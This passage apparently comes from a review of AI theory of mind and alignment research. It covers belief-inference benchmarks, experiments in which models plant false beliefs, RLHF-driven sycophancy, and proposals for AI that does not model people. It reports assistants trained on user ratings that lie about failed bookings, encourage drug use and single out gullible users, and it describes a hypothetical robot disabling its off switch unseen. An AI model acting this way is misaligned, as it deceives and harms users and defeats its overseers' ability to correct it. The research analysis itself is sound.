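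Gong and colleagues read this as evidence that long deliberation harms social reasoning, but some of the failures may be responses that were cut off before the model gave an answer. They limited each response to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and errors by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would take effect. The researchers also found that DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen model did much better without multiple-choice options, because the models had been comparing options instead of working through the story. Neither finding shows that more reasoning makes a model worse at understanding people, but more reasoning clearly doesn't bring the dependable gains seen in mathematics.

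### Knowing what she believes and predicting what she does

An overseer's beliefs matter to a robot mainly because they affect what she does. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can infer beliefs separately from whether they can predict actions, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

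GPT-5 and the other strong models answered more than 95% of the questions about awareness correctly. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others scored at least 30% lower on questions about what the person would do next. Only o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored above 80% on these, at 84.1%. Several small models scored under 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because they tended to predict that Mary would act on something she couldn't know.

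A household robot with this weakness could report that its owner doesn't know about the loose wire behind its off switch, but still expect her to pull the plug instead of using the switch. It would then see no need to warn her.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether large language models lack the ability or fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised what the character knew in 99.4% of the stories but predicted her behaviour in 28.9%. Reminding the model of her mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Adding brief training on a related question and its answer, just before each test question, raised it to 69.7%. The model therefore had much of the ability but needed a prompt to use it.

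The improvement is uneven, though. Showing the same model a solved example improved its predictions of behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. On a test that follows people's changing states of mind over several scenes, the best method raised its score from 19.7% to 32.6%. The size of the gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, which asks about characters' attitudes and then about what follows from their beliefs, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points for all three models.

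### Creating a belief by acting

In all these tests the model only observes. To foresee how a person will react to its own behaviour, an AI has to work out what that person will believe after it acts. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) explains why the classic stories don't test this. Someone can predict where Sally will look without attributing any belief to her, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Changing what Sally thinks requires some understanding of what causes her beliefs and what those beliefs cause her to do. The paper calls this planning theory of mind.

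Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally–Anne test and put the model in the scene. The model receives a list of goals, some about where things are and some about what people believe, and must achieve them all. It can't persuade anyone by talking, but it can send people into and out of rooms, move objects between rooms, put them into containers or take them out, and change their settings, such as the temperature of a minibar. People believe only what they have seen.

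In one example, the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is actually in reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If the laptop is moved before she leaves, she sees it go and the plan fails. A robot could deceive its owner in the same way, by letting her see that the off switch works and then disconnecting it after she has gone out.

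The researchers built 120 lists of goals and set each in five places, including a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. Of these, 440 involved at least one false belief. Some goals were about beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Ava thinks the laptop is in the lobby. Six language models attempted every task. Forty online participants, all of whom had first passed two easy practice tasks, did 15 tasks each on a screen where they could drag characters and objects between rooms.

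For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which all the goals come true and asked the models about it. A model passed only if it got every question right.

| | Created true beliefs | Created false beliefs | Answered questions about false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
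| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

(The figures for true beliefs follow from the differences and variances that Slater and colleagues report.)

Three strong models were again better at explaining situations than at bringing them about. Gemini 2.5 Pro could explain 84% of the finished situations but bring about only 34% of them. GPT-5 shows no such gap overall, but it completed 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong and failed 62 whose questions it got right. A developer would therefore learn little about whether GPT-5 could plant a false belief by asking it about one.

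The two Haiku models, the oldest in the study, created true beliefs about as often as people did but almost never created false ones. To create a true belief, a model only has to let the person see what happens, so it can often succeed by keeping everyone in the same room, whereas creating a false belief requires it to control what the person misses. Every model did better with true beliefs, which Slater and colleagues find encouraging for alignment, but the difference for GPT-5 was only 8 points.

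Longer lists of goals caused the most trouble. GPT-5 succeeded in 60% to 70% of tasks that combined three, four or five basic goals. Results also varied with the setting, although only names and places changed. Tasks were easier in the hotel and harder at the wedding reception. The standard deviation between settings in success with false beliefs was about 4 points for GPT-5 and about 2 for people. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may be relying on associations between words rather than on one general skill. Beliefs about beliefs were no harder than simple beliefs for people and the newer models.

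GPT-5's win over people is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants were doing an unfamiliar puzzle for modest pay and had one attempt at each task. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

A more serious limitation is that the characters go wherever the model sends them without questioning it. Olivia watches the robot bring her and the laptop to the break room and then show her out, but she doesn't suspect a hidden purpose. A real owner would draw conclusions from the robot's behaviour as well as from the laptop's position. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) deals with the cooperative side of this problem, in which a robot tries to make its purpose obvious. The robot has to estimate how the observer interprets its actions, so it needs a model of the observer's model of it. If its estimate differs too much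 from the observer's actual model, the observer may still find its plans hard to read.

Models performed less well in *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), which tested 16 models that handle both images and text on tasks that required coordinating through non-verbal signals, with 200 trials each. Telling a model to reason to a particular depth about its partner's beliefs had no reliable effect on what it did. Most models failed to produce signals that pointed consistently in one direction, and when there was a signal, the partner did not act on it.

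An AI may be able to influence people without inferring their beliefs or foreseeing their reactions, as the title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* suggests. It can use an argument that persuades most people without modelling the particular listener, so a poor score on tests of these abilities would not show that it cannot manipulate its overseer.

### What it takes to anticipate an overseer

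Suppose the robot is about to put the remote off switch on a high shelf to keep it away from the cat. To anticipate its owner's response, it has to predict that she will notice the remote is missing, conclude that the robot has hidden it, want the robot off, and pull the plug. If it gets each step right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The studies in this section provide evidence about the separate steps, but none tested such a sequence on a person who could switch the AI off.

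| What the AI has to predict | Shown so far | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| What she can see | ToMnet inferred how far simulated agents could see. GPT-5 controlled what characters saw well enough to create false beliefs in 80% of tasks. | Real people, who look round corners, forget and get distracted |
| What she will infer | GPT-5 created the intended true beliefs in 88% of tasks, but only in characters who believe exactly what they see. | What she concludes from indirect clues, and above all what she concludes about the AI's motives |
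| What she wants | Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 52% of questions about goals on its own, and 89% when a program tracked events for it. | What she wants the AI itself to do or stop doing, and how its actions change that |
| What she will do | In two-sentence stories, o1-preview was right 84% of the time. GPT-5 did much worse on this than on what people knew. | Whether she will correct the AI or switch it off in response to something it has done |

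## Assistants trained on their users' approval

An AI that can predict how people will react to it may use that ability to win their approval instead of serving them. This can happen without anyone designing it to, because developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, and this training rewards whatever the raters approve of, even when it is bad for them.

### How ratings teach an assistant to predict approval

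In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. If it gives the answers scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Further training then makes the assistant more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a human model that the developers built on purpose. The assistant scores best if it writes as though it had predicted what raters like, even though nobody asks it to predict anyone.

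*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on users' approval makes an assistant more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

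Suppose a user wrongly believes that she can drink alcohol with her medicine. Before training, the assistant agrees with her 30% of the time and otherwise corrects her. If agreeing scores one point more than correcting and β is 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 54%. With a β of 2, the rate rises to 76%. If correcting her scores the extra point instead, a β of 1 lowers the rate to 14%.

Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the error scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score made the assistant agree with errors more often on these prompts and less often on the others.

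If users differ in what they approve of, training on approval also rewards an assistant for learning to tell them apart. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up only to honest advice and 2% give one only to encouragement. An assistant that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users, while one that can tell which users want encouragement can get a thumbs-up from all of them.

### Four settings with simulated users

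Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training does. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, and the cycle began again. There were four settings:

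- **Therapy:** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes replies that encourage her.
- **Bookings:** The assistant tries to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. She tends to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentions the error.
- **Advice:** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, she enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly.
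- **Politics:** The user's question reveals her opinion, and she likes replies that agree with it.

The original model behaved well in most respects, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The assistant encouraged violence and drug use, left out the risks of what users were considering, and endorsed even the most extreme political views. When a booking to New York failed, it told the user the booking had succeeded, or questioned whether she really wanted to make the trip in that weather.

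The lie about the booking works because the user can't see the error message. In the tests that required planting false beliefs, language models had to plan what each character would see, but this assistant didn't need such a plan. It produced varied replies at random, the replies that hid the error got better ratings, and training made them more common.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

Not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which most users rewarded good advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement. The background to each conversation hinted that users in the minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

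Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When shown two almost identical conversations that differed only in the user's character, it encouraged one user and not the other. It also learned to target the minority when the hints in their background did not describe them as gullible.

When the researchers let an assistant trained in this way reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. It sometimes reasoned that deceiving her would help her. Williams and colleagues point out that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. It is therefore weak evidence that the assistant intended to manipulate anyone. A developer who read the reasoning might see only concern for the user.

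The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the assistant trained on them. One version of this filtering used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

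Standard tests missed much of the problem. Training on ratings often did not change the assistant's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded encouragement, the trained assistant scored the same as the original. Adding the safety examples improved the scores but did not make the assistant noticeably less harmful in the therapy setting. A developer who relied on these tests might have concluded that they had fixed the problem.

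All the users were simulated, and the researchers describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became much more harmful. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because the assistant usually knows nothing about the particular rater and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

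### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a similar problem affected ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its underlying model, GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

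The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

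Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried it liked it, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update largely because of those users' reaction. It had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked, so the check was not fully independent of the training.

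This sycophancy was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days. Behaviour aimed at a small minority, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, would have been much harder to spot but could still have affected many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a minority of 2% would be ten million people.

### Flattery and its effects in 2026

Sycophancy continued after that update was withdrawn. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

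In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

Real conversations show a similar conflict between what users approve of and what is good for them. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users sent personal messages the assistant had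 written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". An approving rating given before the regret would have trained the assistant to write more such messages.

Sycophantic advice can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions in a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, it narrowed the gap between their choices by about a fifth. Of the experts surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic had no significant effect on the gap.

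These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared sycophantic AI with non-sycophantic AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot can be worse than a non-sycophantic one and still be better than none. The tasks were also very different, since most people are less invested in a hypothetical portfolio than in a family quarrel.

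Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. All 102 other models they tested favoured the user's leaning, but sycophancy had shown no significant upward trend since 2024. There may therefore be a limit to how much open flattery training on approval produces, because users don't want too much of it. That limit doesn't apply to a lie about a booking, which users like only because they don't know it's a lie.

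### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings. In the collection with the strongest bias towards agreement, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The bias was often largest when the user was right, so some of it was a preference for correct answers.

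How strongly ratings favoured agreement also depended on who gave them. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Raters in a collection designed to capture diverse values favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, although the collections also differ in other ways.

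Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training to find when it appears. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. One model's score for social flattery rose from 41% to 77% during fine-tuning, then fell to 74% during preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

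This is good evidence against the common assumption that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy in ordinary chatbots. It doesn't contradict the experiments by Williams and colleagues, who repeatedly trained a model on ratings from the users it was talking to, because Yang and colleagues studied training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The choice of remedy depends on where sycophancy comes from. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim, just large enough to keep training from increasing such agreement. In the medicine example, with a β of 1, the penalty would be one point and the rate of agreement would stay at 30%. But if most sycophancy comes from earlier training, this penalty leaves most of it in place. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, which is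 difficult when the agreement is only implied.

### The two uses of theory of mind

The cues that helped the therapy assistant find users it could exploit would also help a good counsellor. The chatbot should be more careful about what it suggests to someone who depends heavily on it. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, calls theory of mind "dual-use" for this reason.

An AI that understands people's goals can better act on them. It can communicate and cooperate with people more easily, and help them settle conflicts with one another. Ward also argues that an AI can care about people's preferences for their own sake only if it can have preferences about preferences.

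But the same ability makes deception and manipulation possible. Ward's example is CICERO, an AI that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy. It explained a late reply to another player by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. Theory of mind could also help AI systems cooperate with one another against people. And Ward points out that nobody seriously doubted that advanced AI would understand human values. An AI that understands people better therefore won't necessarily act in their interests.

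A profile of the user helps an assistant give relevant answers, but it also reveals what the user would like to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile just before the user's message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The models received no new training, so the profile was enough to change their behaviour.

### Removing the reward for changing the user

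One reply to Ward's argument is to let the AI keep its model of people but change what it is rewarded for. Assistance games reward an AI for achieving the user's true goal, and treat the user's rating only as evidence of that goal. Lying about a booking would then earn the AI no reward, because the user still wouldn't have a ticket. But a company seldom knows its users' true goals, which is why it relies on ratings.

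Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method that doesn't require designers to know what a person should want. Consider a news app that earns a point for every click. Its recommendations affect its score in two ways:

recommendation → click today

recommendation → reader's tastes → clicks tomorrow

Each arrow means one thing affects the next. The app earns its reward on the first path by recommending something the reader already likes, and on the second by making her tastes more predictable. It can have an incentive to control her tastes only if a chain of arrows runs from its recommendation through her tastes to its reward. A path-specific objective calculates the reward without the arrow from the recommendation to her tastes, although the recommendation still affects them in reality.

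An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises E[R(a, Z(a))], where R is the reward and Z(a) is the state of her tastes after that action. With a path-specific objective, it maximises

E[R(a, Z(d))],

where Z(d) is what her tastes would have been after some default action d. The app still has to predict what she will click on. Its designers also have to estimate Z(d), by simulating a harmless app, by using a rule for how tastes usually develop, or by assuming that they stay the same.

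The same calculation applies to the user who is unsure about smoking. Suppose honest advice leaves a 20% chance that she tries it and persuasive advice raises this to 70%. She gives later replies an average rating of 0.9 if she smokes and 0.6 if she doesn't. An ordinary assistant expects a rating of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 from honest advice and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 from persuasive advice, so it gives persuasive advice. If honest advice is the default, a path-specific objective uses the 20% chance in both calculations. Both kinds of advice then have an expected rating of 0.66, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to persuade her.

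Farquhar and colleagues use "delicate" for things, like tastes and beliefs, that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing in the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes her into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if she were still in the path, so it gains nothing by pushing her and goes the long way. If she falls in by accident, it takes the short way and has no reason to pull her out.

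They also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Three versions of the objective slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But none stopped it, and even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. The method removes the system's incentive to change users, but its recommendations can still change them as a side effect. The method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

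Designers also can't measure the path-specific score over several steps by experiment alone, because it combines the results of one action with the tastes a person would have had after a different action, and nobody can observe both at once. A simulation can supply the missing part, but only if it models people accurately enough.

The method also does little about plain flattery. Users in the therapy and politics settings already wanted encouragement or agreement, so the assistant could earn a thumbs-up without changing them. In the booking setting, designers could treat the user's belief about her ticket as delicate. The assistant would then no longer be rewarded for lying, but it wouldn't be rewarded for telling her the truth either. The indifferent robot lacked the same incentive, so it had no reason to mention a gas leak.

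### The model of people or the reward

The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that the danger comes mainly from what the training rewards. Their model gave mostly good advice at first but became harmful after repeated training on flawed ratings. In the booking setting, removing the model's ability to tell users apart wouldn't have helped, because no user could see the error and the same lie worked on everyone.

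The exploitation depends on the assistant's ability to tell users apart as well as on the reward. In the example where 2% of users want encouragement, an assistant without that ability would earn the most reward by being honest with everyone, whereas one that can identify the 2% earns more by exploiting them. When the reward is flawed, a better model of people can therefore make an assistant more dangerous and its behaviour harder to detect. Removing that model would protect those users from being singled out, but it would leave the assistant unable to recognise when someone who depended on it needed more careful advice.

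## A proposal to build AI that does not model people

An assistant that couldn't tell its users apart couldn't single out the gullible ones. Some researchers have taken this idea much further and suggested building advanced AI that understands machines, molecules or mathematics but knows very little about minds. The indifferent robot may be able to predict its owner but has no reason to interfere with her, whereas an AI that doesn't model people might have a reason but would lack the knowledge to interfere well.

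### The behaviorist genie

In *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, Yudkowsky describes an AI that may model minds only through an approved class of simple models. It could still model an engine or a chemical plant in full detail. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied what people do without discussing the details of what goes on in their minds.

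For the household robot, the approved class might include a tally of how often its owner has switched it off. It would exclude a model in which the wire behind the switch is loose but she believes the switch works. The robot could then estimate how likely she is to press the switch tonight, but it couldn't work out what to say to talk her out of it.

Yudkowsky thinks this restriction might reduce several dangers. An AI with a detailed model of its programmers could deceive and manipulate them, and the model might be conscious and suffer. An AI that understood minds, including its own, would find it easier to improve itself, and its simulation of a hostile superintelligence elsewhere in the universe might influence it.

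There are two broad ways to build such a genie. In one, the AI can rewrite itself, but it detects when a problem is turning into one about minds and hands that problem to the approved models. In the other, the AI runs on fixed algorithms that its designers understand, and they limit its ability to model people from the start.

It is difficult to detect when an AI is modelling people, because people affect many of the things it might need to predict. For example, electricity demand in a street rises at half past six because people come home and cook. A model that extrapolates from last week's demand seems harmless, but a more accurate one might track who is at home and what they plan to do. Arbital's entry requires a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human, or to model something that people only partly affect. It allows a possible exception for the programmers, whose intentions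 the AI could model in more detail, though not well enough to manipulate them.

Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI models it. But Arbital's entry warns that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI proposed a new subject involving people every second. Monitors would then receive 86,400 requests a day. If each took a minute to check, they would need 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

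The restriction also has to stay in place when the AI changes. A genie that performs better with a richer model of people has a reason to remove the restriction or to build a helper without it. Yudkowsky accepts that most of the work on corrigibility would still be necessary. Even a robot that knows nothing about its owner's mind may lock the kitchen door to keep the cat out, which could also stop the owner from getting in to switch it off.

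### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI asked safety researchers to put more effort into methods that work without modelling people. They didn't propose a particular design, and they wanted this work to continue alongside research that relies on human models.

They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan that looks good. They worry about models that capture these procedures, for example a network that accurately predicts whether people will say yes to a described outcome.

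Suppose a city asks an AI to design its public transport. The AI's designers first test it on invented cities, and its plans look sensible and come with measurements and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these plans more if the AI had produced them without modelling people, because an AI that models its reviewers may have found a plan that appeals to them instead of one that suits the city.

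Suppose, for illustration, that half the AI's plans are good and that reviewers approve 95% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved plan has about a 90% chance of being good. If the AI has learned what impresses reviewers, they might approve 70% of the bad plans despite being as careful as before, and an approved plan would then have only a 58% chance of being good.

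Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past exams instead of the subject. The higher the student's mark, the less reliably it measures what the student knows. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it trained a model partly on users' approval and then relied on their approval to check the result.

Leaving out human models doesn't make the audit fully independent. If reviewers spot a flaw, the designers will change the system and try again, and after enough attempts they may end up with a system whose flaws the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this effect weaker than the one human models produce, because it occurs only when people reject a design. An AI that models its reviewers can test every plan against their likely reaction before they see any of them.

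The next argument for the proposal concerns programming errors. If a mistake reverses the sign of an AI's objective, an AI meant to solve abstract puzzles would fail at them, while an AI whose objective is a detailed account of what people value might pursue whatever people most want to avoid. Accurate knowledge of people's values also creates a security problem, because someone else can coerce an AI that cares about those values by threatening to violate them.

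Errors could also lead to manipulation, because a good psychological model shows where people's judgement fails and which loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Experiments by Williams and colleagues only partly support this. Their therapy assistant needed to tell users apart to exploit them, but their booking assistant learned to lie without telling users apart.

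The remaining arguments apply only to very detailed models, not to a simple tally of how often an owner presses a switch. A detailed simulation of a person might share whatever makes people morally important, in which case running or deleting it could be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". A system that predicts how people plan might also come to contain a planner with aims of its own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people makes this only slightly more likely.

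### What such an AI could do

Kumar and Garrabrant also describe the difficulties of this approach. An AI that doesn't model people might be very good at proving theorems or arranging atoms, but somebody would still have to use those abilities to bring about a better future. Most useful tasks, such as designing a transport system for passengers, refer to people. The designers would have to translate each task into a precise problem that the AI could solve without knowing about people.

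The designers could give the AI a table of how many trips people make between each pair of districts, and ask it to minimise total travel time within a budget. The AI would then need no model of the passengers. But the table would be a prediction about people that the designers had made in advance, and it would be out of date once a new line changed where people chose to live. The objective would also leave things out. If nobody had mentioned wheelchairs, the AI might save money by building stations without lifts.

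Some information about people would reach such an AI anyway. Even abstract puzzles can reveal something about the people who designed them. Copying human thinking may also be the best way to do some tasks, and an AI that did so would probably learn a lot about human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human-made text and video, so that it is less likely to develop human models by default. They also say that designers should decide early whether to use human models, because any they do use need to be very good.

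Paul Christiano doubted that the genie was worth working on until researchers had run out of urgent problems. In a comment on Arbital, he wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. They would do so only if they were extremely well coordinated and all the reasonable alternatives had failed. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could control only as long as it didn't think about them. He thought a system that fragile probably had a deep flaw that would cause trouble in some other way.

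Christiano's second objection is convincing for an AI that would manipulate people if it knew how. It is weaker against the argument about audits, which applies even if the AI has no hostile aim. The AI's search for plans that reviewers will approve is enough to make their approval less reliable.

### The debate between Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant returned to the subject in a February 2021 debate with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant thought it plausible that a highly capable AI would be much easier to make safe if it worked on physics and didn't model people. Yet the best-known safety plans relied on modelling people. Assistance games make the AI learn what a person wants, and Christiano's main proposal trains it on how people break problems down with the help of AI assistants.

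Shah argued that how much an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on who provides the feedback in training. An AI that people train to do physics will mostly learn physics, while an AI that sells things will learn about customers even if a computer does all the scoring.

Garrabrant replied that it also depends on what the feedback is about. If an AI designs bridges and a simulator checks whether each one stands, the score carries almost no information about people. If engineers also read the AI's reasoning and mark the steps they find convincing, the AI can learn what convinces engineers. Shah agreed, and gave a rough guess that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people tenfold in physics but add only about 1% in sales, where the task already requires so much of it.

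This creates a dilemma, because developers give feedback on reasoning partly to keep an AI from reaching good results by dangerous methods. Without that feedback, the AI has to discover how to reason through its own long search, and its methods may be too alien for anyone to understand. Garrabrant acknowledged this risk and didn't claim to know which side of the dilemma was worse.

Garrabrant had also refined the idea that modelling is close to manipulation. He was more concerned that overseers couldn't tell the two apart than that an AI doing one was likely to drift into the other. A museum guard at night only has to notice that somebody is there, but during opening hours the guard has to work out which visitor is a thief. Similarly, an overseer who inspects a physics AI only has to notice that it is thinking about people. If the AI is allowed to model people, she has to determine whether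 it is doing so to help them or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight but agreed that the second task was harder.

Shah mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of advanced science without human models. It shows that an AI can be extremely useful without any information about its users. But AlphaFold does only one job, and Shah thought an AI was unlikely to learn to reason well across all of science without learning from people, because learning from people is so much easier than rediscovering how to reason. Garrabrant thought something like self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, might work for parts of mathematics or physics.

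Shah also expected the protection to fail as such a system became more capable. An AI slightly more intelligent than people might be unable to deceive them if it knew nothing about them. A far more intelligent AI with its own goals might look for more resources, discover that people controlled them, and quickly learn how people behave. An AI that had never heard of humans but knew about agents in general might still infer that someone was running its computer. Garrabrant agreed that the approach could only be temporary.

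Shah and Garrabrant both thought the plan was unlikely to work. Shah considered training on human feedback at least a hundred times more likely to succeed and wouldn't have put resources into this plan. Garrabrant wasn't satisfied with any existing plan and wanted researchers to study both approaches, because the two could fail in different ways.

### Whether a capable agent can avoid modelling people

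Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach many multi-step goals must contain a world model. This seems to count against the proposal, because if people are part of the agent's environment, the model must cover them too.

Richens and colleagues illustrate such goals with a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and tell her about it. Suppose each step of a repair works 90% of the time. A six-step repair then succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and a seven-step repair with probability 0.48. If a near-perfect robot attempts the six-step repair but looks for the engineer when the repair takes seven steps, we can infer that its chance of finding her is between 0.48 and 0.53. The robot's policy therefore contains a prediction about a person, even though nobody gave it a model of people.

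The proof works even if the agent is competent only at a small set of either-or choices like this one. The agent can also be unreliable. As long as its failure rate relative to the best possible agent stays below 100%, the error can be made as small as one likes by considering agents that can handle longer sequences of sub-goals. In the experiments, the average error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sequence length, so quadrupling the length an agent could handle about halved the error.

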